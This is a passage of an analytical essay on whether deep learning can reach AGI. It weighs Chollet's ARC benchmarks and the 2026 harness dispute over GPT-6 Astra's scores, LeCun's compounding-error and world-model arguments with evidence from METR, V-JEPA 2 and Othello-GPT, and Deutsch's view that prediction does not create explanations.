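For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the tester places on solving it. C is a curriculum, a possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula. P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and E for experience, the relevant new information it receives in training. GD is generalisation difficulty, which is how far the solution goes beyond what the training examples directly supply.

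Chollet measures P, E and GD against the shortest computer program that solves the task. P is the share of that program that the untrained system already contains. GD is the share still missing after combining the untrained system with the simplest program that scores perfectly on the training examples. (Chollet describes GD in words as the share that training explains, but his formula gives the unexplained share, as the rest of his argument requires.) If the simplest program for the training examples also passes the test, GD is zero, and the task adds nothing to the system's measured intelligence.

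Suppose that systems A and B learn the same game to the same standard, and that the shortest winning program is 1,000 bits long. Each system starts with 100 of those bits, so P is 0.1. The training examples supply another 300, which leaves 600, so GD is 0.6. System A absorbs the examples at once, and its E is 0.3. System B absorbs little each time and has to go through the examples again and again. Information that B has not yet absorbed counts as new at every repetition, so B's total might come to 2,900 bits, an E of 2.9. With ω, θ and p(C) all set to 1, the results are:

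| System | Skill | P + E | Intelligence on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 / 3.0 = 0.2 |

An ordinary benchmark would rate the two systems as equal, but on Chollet's measure A is seven and a half times as intelligent.

The formula can guide the design of a test but cannot score a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet offers it as a useful definition, not the only true one. The formula counts only relevant knowledge, so it penalises a language model heavily for training on a million similar puzzles, but barely for training on most of the web if none of that text helps with the task.

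*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue critical of Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. A slow learner may end up with better ideas than a quick one. Chollet also assumes in his formula that a system is trying to become skilled at the tasks it meets, and he expressly leaves open why it should, so a system could score very highly without choosing any of its own goals.

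### The three ARC tests

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns and use up to ten colours. In a simple task, the first grids might contain green outlines, some closed and some with gaps, and the second grids would be the same except that yellow fills every closed outline. The test taker has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid.

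The ARC tasks need no language or schooling. They rely on what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which covers objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Each task has its own rule, so memorising other tasks should not help much, and each comes with only a few examples, too few for ordinary training.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with more steps. People spend about 300 seconds on one of its tasks, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run contests on the tests.

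ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or what counts as winning, and has to discover both by acting. The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities the games test, but the designers have already decided what wins each game, and the standard prompt gives the model the goal of winning. The games therefore don't test the freedom to choose goals, which is what the fixed-goal objection is about.

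The score for each level depends on the number of moves:

score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the model makes. A model that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 scores 1 per cent. A small cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more. The score does not count thinking between moves, so it measures how efficiently a model uses experience but not how efficiently it uses computing power.

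The foundation says that people can solve all the games, but it included a game if at least two of ten testers finished it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent, not 100. The human baseline has also changed. At the launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April it was roughly the median of the players who finished a level, and the foundation gave the same model 0.50 per cent.

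### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The winning program in the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations, and similar programs dominated for the next three years. Language models that answered without extended reasoning did badly, and the foundation reported that the newest ones still performed poorly in March 2026.

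Deep learning first did well in the 2024 contest, where test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights using the examples in each task, reached 53.5 per cent. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. The version released the next spring scored 41 per cent on its low setting and 53 per cent on medium, and neither passed 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The best entry in the 2025 contest reached 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. By spring 2026, scores on that test were close to the maximum, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

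On ARC-AGI-3, the rise from under 1 per cent to the first high score took less than six months. The foundation, ddxgz and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* give these scores for the private games, all under the foundation's own minimal set-up:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
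| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

### Two figures for GPT-6 Astra

On the same day, the foundation also published a score of 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores came from the same model weights run in different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use, what it remembers between steps and how it manages long histories.

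Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. It loses the private reasoning that led to each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the private reasoning and compress a long history into a shorter one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these:

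| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Memory made a larger difference than reasoning effort. OpenAI had argued in July that the official harness was holding its models back. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It also dropped the oldest part of the game history once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the history, Sol's score on the easier public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before.

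The foundation had a good reason to distrust harnesses. Earlier in the year, researchers had built one with strategies for a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no strategies for the games. It supplies memory, which the human testers also had. TNW notes that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as inaccessible to rival developers.

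The 99.9 per cent is therefore reasonable evidence of what Astra can do with its normal memory. Many news reports, including TNW's, wrongly compared it with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's lead is large on either harness. On the Standard harness, it scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8. For the other harness, a commenter in *GPT-6 Astra*, a forum thread that kibae started, quoted OpenAI's estimate that Sol would have scored about 30 per cent.

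The dispute also weakens earlier failures as evidence that models cannot learn, since some of the shortfall in scores below 1 per cent may have come from the harness making them forget. Difficulty with perception may also have lowered scores, because a model receives each picture as thousands of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines results on the test. The foundation had concluded that perception was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 did well on one game through the same interface once it had the right strategy.

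### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games, but it acknowledges that Astra has reached human parity by this measure.

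Astra was far less cost-efficient than the human testers. If the 99.9 per cent run covered each of the 55 games in its test set once, it cost about $340 a game, while the testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses. The foundation's own contest does limit computing power, by requiring entries to run offline on one graphics processor within nine hours.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize replied that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Much human work has none of these features, and "any skill" includes many abilities that 135 games cannot test. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, similarly argued in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*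 that the test measures fluid intelligence, the ability to handle novel problems, and leaves out many other parts of human intelligence.

### Do the results refute Chollet?

The dates of Chollet's remarks matter because he made the harshest of them before reasoning models existed. On 3 October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his statement that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "five to 10 years", but he said this on a podcast in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. He also doubted then that language models alone would ever master ARC, and thought that existing methods had reached a plateau.

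Chollet then narrowed his criticism. In a 2025 talk, reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he said that the era of just enlarging models was over and that the field was moving to systems that adapt to new problems. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), written for a workshop late that year, he wrote that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". The foundation's spring 2026 paper, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, describes reasoning models as having some real fluid intelligence and forecasts that AI agents will transform most of the economy.

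He also came to expect models to master the tests sooner. In February 2026 he expected them to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, or sooner if companies targeted it directly. In April, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he said any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Scores rose rapidly within five months, and ARC Prize called the rise meaningful progress.

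Chollet's claim about pretraining has held up. Enlarging language models for five years did not solve ARC-AGI-1, and scores rose when systems began to adapt or reason during the test. This makes Chollet one of the mildest critics of deep learning.

The results are much worse for anyone who hoped ARC would show a limit of deep learning itself. A reasoning model is still a neural network, and defenders of deep learning already count written reasoning as part of their approach. Astra even behaves much like the intelligent system in Chollet's 2019 paper, which generates a program for each new task. When it could run code, Astra wrote a route-finder for a maze game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards. Marcus could call that combination of neural network and code neurosymbolic, as he does with coding agents.

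Chollet can still ask how much Astra knew beforehand. The foundation believes that models trained on enormous numbers of tasks similar to those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent such tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. As evidence, the foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the mapping nor the test. In the 2019 formula, such a model would have a high P, because its skill would have come from knowledge it gained in training.

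For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation released only 25 games and deliberately made the private ones different. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on thousands of invented games in the same format. ARC Prize reports no sign that Astra had done so, but only OpenAI knows what Astra was trained on. Without that information, nobody can estimate P. Astra's few moves show that it used experience within the games efficiently, but not how much relevant practice it had beforehand.

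### The charge that passed tests get replaced

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed that whenever a computer did something clever, critics said it was not thinking. Chollet answered in 2019 that the critics were often right, because a chess program displays the intelligence of its makers. The same answer would not justify dismissing a program that did well on ARC, because he designed ARC to test the acquisition of skills rather than a particular skill.

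In the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, one poster predicted that once an AI passed the test, Chollet would accuse the companies of gaming it and release ARC-AGI-4. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* charges more broadly that independent critics keep moving the goalposts. The forum prediction was half right, since ARC Prize accepted Astra's result as a major advance but is already considering successors that would test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself.

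The foundation says it aims to measure the remaining gap between machines and people, which it calls a moving target. It never promised that a pass would prove AGI. This is coherent, but it makes the evidence one-sided, because a failure can show that a system is not yet general, while after a pass the designers only look for another failure. Anyone who cited scores below 1 per cent against deep learning in March 2026 could no longer do so by September.

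*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a scientific objection to the ARC series, warning that Chollet's approach may define AGI so tightly around one class of abstract puzzle that the test measures aptitude for those puzzles. Harder puzzles would not answer this objection, but open-ended tasks might. Walsh thinks there will probably never be a single test for AGI, and Deutsch doubts that any test can establish general intelligence.

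## Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world

Yann LeCun's objection concerns less predictable settings than ARC's games, which take place on small grids where the same move always has the same result. In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can write code and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table, or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice as a 17-year-old can. He answers that people and animals predict the results of their actions and plan accordingly, whereas language models only continue text.

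According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun left Meta after 12 years to work on an alternative to language models. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. He grants that language models "are becoming really good at generating code" (The News International, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*), but denies that this leads to human-level intelligence. In a lecture, he described the industry's bet that it will as "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026).

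LeCun objects to language models, not to deep learning, which AMI also uses. He dislikes the term AGI because he considers human intelligence highly specialised, but he has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass it.

LeCun has two independent arguments against language models. The first is that small errors add up as a model writes, and the second is that text carries too little information about the physical world.

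### Compounding errors

Language models are autoregressive, which means that each token they write becomes part of the input for the next, so a mistake can affect everything that follows. LeCun defines e as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If e is the same at every step, if errors are independent of one another and if the model never repairs them, then

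P(n correct steps) = (1 − e)ⁿ

In the table below, e is set to 0.001, or one error per thousand steps. The middle column gives the chance of success under LeCun's assumptions. The last column gives the chance if the system repairs 99 per cent of its errors, which leaves one unrepaired error per 100,000 steps.

| Steps | No repairs | 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

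In posts copied on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. His algebra is right, since even the last column of the table falls towards zero if the task is long enough. But at 10,000 steps, changing the assumption about repair turns a system that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests a model in which success need not fall towards zero. At each step, a system that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and a system that has gone wrong recovers with probability r. In the long run, the system is on track for a share r / (r + e) of the time. If e is 0.001 and r is 0.1, the share is 99 per cent, however long the task. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits the success rates of real systems,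 but reports no result.

The argument also assumes that errors are independent. If half of all tasks have no errors and half have an error rate of 0.002 per step, the average is still 0.001, but the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises from 37 to about 57 per cent, because the errors fall on the same tasks. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). Fridman asked whether training might instead pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun was still making the argument in September 2025, when he told a seminar that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

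LeCun's formula is more realistic for some kinds of work than for others, because a system can repair an error only if it notices it in time. Lean's proof checker reports a faulty step at once, and a failed software test alerts a coding agent to a problem. A factual mistake in an essay produces no such signal, and an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't recover it even if it notices the mistake.

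### How long a task models can finish

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By May, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

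In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its set contains too few tasks of that length. The horizon measures how long a person would need for a task, not how long the model works or how many tokens it writes. METR also cautions that most of its tasks are self-contained and have results a computer can score, so an agent can often check its own work, and that horizons may be shorter where it can't.

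These figures are consistent with LeCun's formula. Under it, halving e doubles the length of task that a model completes half the time, so a 90-fold rise in the horizon could mean that e fell 90-fold. But the figures do refute the practical conclusion that autoregressive models can't complete long tasks. GPT-4 and its successors all write one token after another, and the length of task they can finish has grown from minutes to hours.

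The way a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer is a better test of LeCun's argument than the growth of its time horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that METR's early data roughly fitted a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. It implies that the horizon for 99 per cent success is about a seventieth of the horizon for 50 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 99 per cent horizon would be under five minutes, compared with more than five hours at 50 per cent. If Ord's fit holds for newer models, LeCun has a good point about reliability. But errors in individual tokens aren't the only possible cause of a constant failure rate. It would also appear if long tasks consisted of many parts and the model had some chance of being unable to do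 each one.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models carry out a plan they don't have to devise. The models were given a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, they had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total, which required no outside knowledge. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, and the models then made more mistakes. LeCun assumes that errors are independent, but here earlier errors made later ones more likely, so these models did worse than they would have under his assumption. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason at length before answering largely did not, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

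The Apple puzzles that Marcus's supporters cite showed a similar weakness in earlier reasoning models, which failed to carry out a procedure correctly even when they were given it. Training has since reduced the problem, although models still write token by token. LeCun had said a real solution would require them to stop doing so.

### What text leaves out

LeCun's other argument starts from a comparison of quantities. LeCun estimates that a typical language model trains on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each:

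3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old child, by contrast, has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumes that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes

So a small child has taken in slightly more data through sight than the model has from text, and the child's data is about objects, space and movement. LeCun concludes that a system needs sensory data to reach human-level intelligence.

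Counting bytes doesn't establish this. A child who stares at a blank wall receives as many bytes as one who watches a football match. Most of what the eye sees in one second repeats the second before, while text is far more condensed. People blind from birth also understand the physical world. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun answers that blind children learn from touch. That is plausible, but then the number of bytes passing along the optic nerve can't be what matters.

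A more specific version of the argument has already failed. In an earlier interview with Fridman, in 2022, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table will move if someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. Within a year or so, ChatGPT could answer questions of this kind. People rarely state the fact in writing, but a network can learn it from the many things they write that would make no sense if it were false.

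The argument also fits present systems less well than those of 2022, because developers now train the leading models on images as well as text, and some models accept video. LeCun replies that generative training is the wrong method for such data. A generative model learns to reproduce its data piece by piece. This works for text because the number of possible next tokens is limited and the model can give each one a probability. The next second of a video could unfold in vastly more ways, most of which differ only in details that nobody could predict. In early experiments by LeCun, networks trained to predict future pixels produced a blur, roughly the average of all the possible continuations.

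### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, doesn't have to predict the details. Suppose that it trains on a video of a car driving past trees. One training step goes as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the present part of the video into an encoding, a long list of numbers.
2. A second encoder turns the future part of the video into another encoding.
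3. A predictor, also a neural network, estimates the second encoding from the first.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the estimate and the actual second encoding.

Because the procedure never reconstructs the image, the encoding can keep the car's position, which is predictable, and leave out the unpredictable fluttering of the leaves.

The method fails if the encoders give every video the same encoding, because the predictor is then always right even though the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, which training doesn't adjust directly. A newer remedy, SIGReg, which LeCun developed with Randall Balestriero, pushes the encodings of different inputs to spread out in all directions so that they can't all be the same.

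A system trained in this way can predict what will happen, but it can't yet choose what to do. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes predicting what usually comes next, predicting what would follow from a particular action, and working out what would have happened if things had been different. LeCun reserves the term "world model" for systems that can do at least the second. He defines it as a causal model that takes an observation and an action and predicts an encoding of the outcome. He explicitly excludes video generators, however realistic their output. To plan, a system tries out many actions in its world model and picks the ones whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

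He contrasts this with agents built on language models, which he says go straight from situation to action and can't imagine the effects of what they do. That claim is too strong for the models of 2026, because a reasoning model can write out what would happen if it took a step, reject that step and consider another. GPT-6 Astra went further in ARC's maze game, where it wrote a program that used the rules it had worked out to search for a route. This is close to what LeCun means by planning with a world model, although the game, unlike a kitchen, has exact rules.

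### V-JEPA 2 and AMI Labs

LeCun and his former colleagues at Meta published the fullest test of the idea so far in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). They trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. In this stage they hid patches of each clip and had the network predict the encodings of the hidden parts. The resulting system was good at recognising movements and better than earlier systems at anticipating what a person in a kitchen would do one second later, though its accuracy fell for longer intervals.

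They then froze the encoder and trained a smaller network on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements. This network, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned to predict the encoding of the next frame from the current frame and a movement. To control a robot, it searches for movements whose predicted result resembles a picture of the goal. It carries out the first movement, then plans again from a new frame.

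Assran and colleagues tried it on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. For comparison, they used Octo, a system that learns to imitate recorded robot movements and had seen far more of them. Each system had ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. These are the average success rates:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
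| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

A comparison with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, tests LeCun's claim about generative models more directly. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each movement and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts with the cup and 50 per cent with the box. These results support the claim that predicting encodings is more practical for planning. However, the search using Cosmos covered a tenth as many candidate movements at each stage, and Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos.

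The robots had a good deal of help from people. For picking up and placing, a person supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal, so the system did not have to work out that it must grasp the cup before moving it. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. The system was trained on a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, so a JEPA doesn't yet have whatever lets a child learn so much from so little.

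V-JEPA 2-AC also suffers from compounding errors. LeCun's slides describe this kind of world model as autoregressive, since each predicted encoding is the starting point for the next, and Assran and colleagues report that its predictions get worse the further ahead they go. The robot limits these errors by observing its surroundings again after every movement, much as a coding agent limits its errors by running tests. LeCun hopes to solve the problem with a hierarchy in which higher levels predict further ahead in less detail, but V-JEPA 2-AC does not have one. If compounding errors doom language models, they should doom this system too, unless new observations can correct them, in which case feedback can do the same for a language model.

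AMI Labs has published little that would settle the matter. The main item is LeWorldModel, which French Tech Journal lists as AMI research and describes as a JEPA that learns from pixels. In his slides, LeCun presents it as a world model trained with SIGReg and includes some planning results. In July 2026 he said that the V-JEPA models can already flag physically impossible events in video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, gives AMI as a leading example of such secrecy. According to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned at the outset that the company would start with fundamental research and could not release a product in three months.

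### The board inside Othello-GPT

Some researchers have looked inside networks trained on sequences to see whether they contain a model of what the sequences describe. The classic case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained only to predict the next move in the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). A move in Othello can turn over several of the opponent's discs. The network was trained on millions of lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, but almost all the moves it predicted were legal.

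They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for a network with random weights. But the probe might have been working out the board itself, so Li and colleagues altered the first network's internal activity to represent a board with one disc changed. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was evidently using its record of the board to predict moves.

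To keep that record, the network has to work out which discs each move turns over, which means predicting the result of an action in an abstract form. In a very small domain, this comes close to LeCun's own definition of a world model, and the network learned it through the next-token training that he says can't produce one. But a list of Othello moves completely determines the position, while no description of a dinner table specifies where everything on it is. A network can also predict well without having a good model. Another transformer learned to predict planetary orbits without learning the law of gravity, a result that matters more for Deutsch's argument. Othello-GPT refutes the claim that predicting sequences can never produce a world model, but it doesn't show how good a large language model's model of the physical world is.

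### Humanity's Sixth Sense

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a benchmark by Guo, Gu and colleagues from autumn 2026, tests the kind of everyday understanding that LeCun has in mind. It has 522 questions about photographs and short videos whose answers are implied but not shown. One question is whether a car would fit between two parked cars, and another is why a man stops running after a bus. People scored 93.1 per cent. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 per cent, and most scored below 40 per cent.

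Without the pictures, Astra's score dropped to 6.6 per cent, so it was not relying on the wording alone. Of 8,573 wrong answers classified, 53 per cent came from misperceiving something visible, such as a size or the direction a person was facing, and 41 per cent from failing to infer something hidden, such as a motive or an earlier event. Only 5 per cent came from faulty reasoning about facts the model had right. This is roughly what LeCun would expect from systems that learned mostly from text.

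The models did better with software that let them inspect the pictures repeatedly. On a subset of the questions, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8 to 51.3 per cent, and Astra reached the highest score, 59.3 per cent. Looking again helped them find details they had missed, but it hardly reduced mistakes about depth, such as treating two objects that overlap in the picture as equally far away.

These longer runs are also hard to reconcile with the compounding-error argument. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote about 42,000 tokens of reasoning per question and got 57.7 per cent right. If each token had carried a one in a thousand chance of an error it couldn't recover from, its chance of answering a question correctly would have been less than one in a billion billion.

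People do outperform the models, but the size of the gap depends partly on how Guo and colleagues chose the questions. They discarded about 85 per cent of the 3,466 questions annotators had written, including any whose answers reviewers disagreed on, so the human score is higher than it would be for everyday scenes in general. The gap is also closing quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5 per cent on the full set without extra software, and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 44.6 per cent.

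Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws the opposite conclusion from the results. In *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026) points out that many people expected such questions to require a different kind of AI with its own spatial world model, and he takes the scores of ordinary language models as "something of a counter" to that view. He has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the point is fair, because a system with no grasp of physical scenes would not get half the questions right. The benchmark can't show whether LeCun's approach would do better, since none of the 25 models is a JEPA. V-JEPA 2 couldn't take the test on its own, because it produces encodings and not answers. Assran and colleagues had to connect it to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos.

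## David Deutsch's argument that prediction does not create explanations

LeCun wants networks to predict encodings of the world instead of tokens. David Deutsch thinks that better prediction of either kind brings AGI no closer, because a general intelligence creates explanations and nobody yet knows how to write a program that does so. He argued this in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, where he wrote that research on AGI "has made no progress whatever" in six decades. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a talk he gave in Cambridge, says that "progress in AI is not progress in AGI."

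The argument has five steps:

1. Computers are universal, so some program for AGI must exist.
2. People are universal explainers, which means that they can create and understand any explanation that anything else can.
3. Explanations begin as guesses, which people then criticise and improve. Nobody derives them from data.
4. Nobody knows how to program this kind of guessing.
5. Building better predictors is therefore no progress towards AGI.

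### Universal computers

A universal computer can do any computation that any other computer can, if it has the right program and enough time and memory. In 1985 Deutsch used quantum theory to argue that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical object to any desired accuracy. Ordinary computers can do the same computations, though some would take them far longer. A brain is a physical object, so an ordinary computer with the right program could do everything a brain does, including creating explanations.

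In a conversation published as Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the principle but doubted its practical value. He said engineers will not reach AGI just by building a universal computer. Deutsch agreed, saying that a universal computer comes with almost no knowledge and that the real problem is to create the knowledge needed to write the program.

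Universality therefore shows that AGI is possible, but not how to build it. It doesn't count against deep learning either, because a neural network runs on an ordinary computer, and the program that must exist could be a transformer with the right weights. Deutsch's objection has to be that training won't find those weights.

Pinker also questioned whether anyone needs a general system. He thinks of intelligence as a set of mechanisms that solve certain problems in certain environments, and he argued that nobody wants one machine that both flies people across the Atlantic and performs brain surgery. Deutsch answered that nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require. In 1900, people looking for a source of unlimited electricity would not have thought of studying the uranium atom. If they had built a machine that couldn't think about uranium, it could never have invented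 nuclear power.

This is a good argument against narrow systems, but language models are not narrow in that way because they train on text about almost everything. Deutsch also argued that a creative system must be able to change its values, which is part of the fixed-goal objection.

### Are people universal explainers?

In *David Deutsch*, an episode of Patel's podcast, Patel pressed Deutsch on whether there is anything people cannot explain. Deutsch argues that the brain is a universal computer, so its hardware limits only its speed and memory, and technology can extend both. If aliens or AGIs had concepts that people could never grasp, the obstacle would have to be in the brain's software. Deutsch thinks there is no such obstacle, because explaining is a general procedure that works on any subject.

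The argument is weaker about software than about hardware, because a brain that could run any program might still be running one that cannot produce every explanation. Deutsch himself often points out that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, but its program only washes clothes.

Patel pointed out that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing, and Deutsch said that they could in principle. In Deutsch's view, unless they have brain damage, they lack software, meaning the ideas and interests that a person picks up and can change. He gave the example of his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but never will. Nothing in Hall's brain prevents it, but he doesn't want it enough to put in the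 work of learning it.

Patel then raised studies of identical twins adopted by different families. The correlation between the twins' IQ scores is about 0.8, roughly the same as when people take the test twice on different days. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share a trait, unknown to researchers, that leads parents to treat them alike without noticing. This is a poor explanation by Deutsch's own standards, because one could adjust the unknown trait to fit almost any result. But he doesn't need it, since some people may be born much quicker at learning than others even if everyone can eventually understand any explanation.

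Patel's last example was a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle, although it has never seen another animal do so. This looks like a guess followed by a test. Deutsch replied that a cat's genes contain a vast amount of knowledge, enough to produce useful behaviour in surroundings no cat has met. In the same way, a wolf dodges trees it has never seen. Deutsch considers storytelling a typical creative act, similar to forming an explanation, and neither animal can do it.

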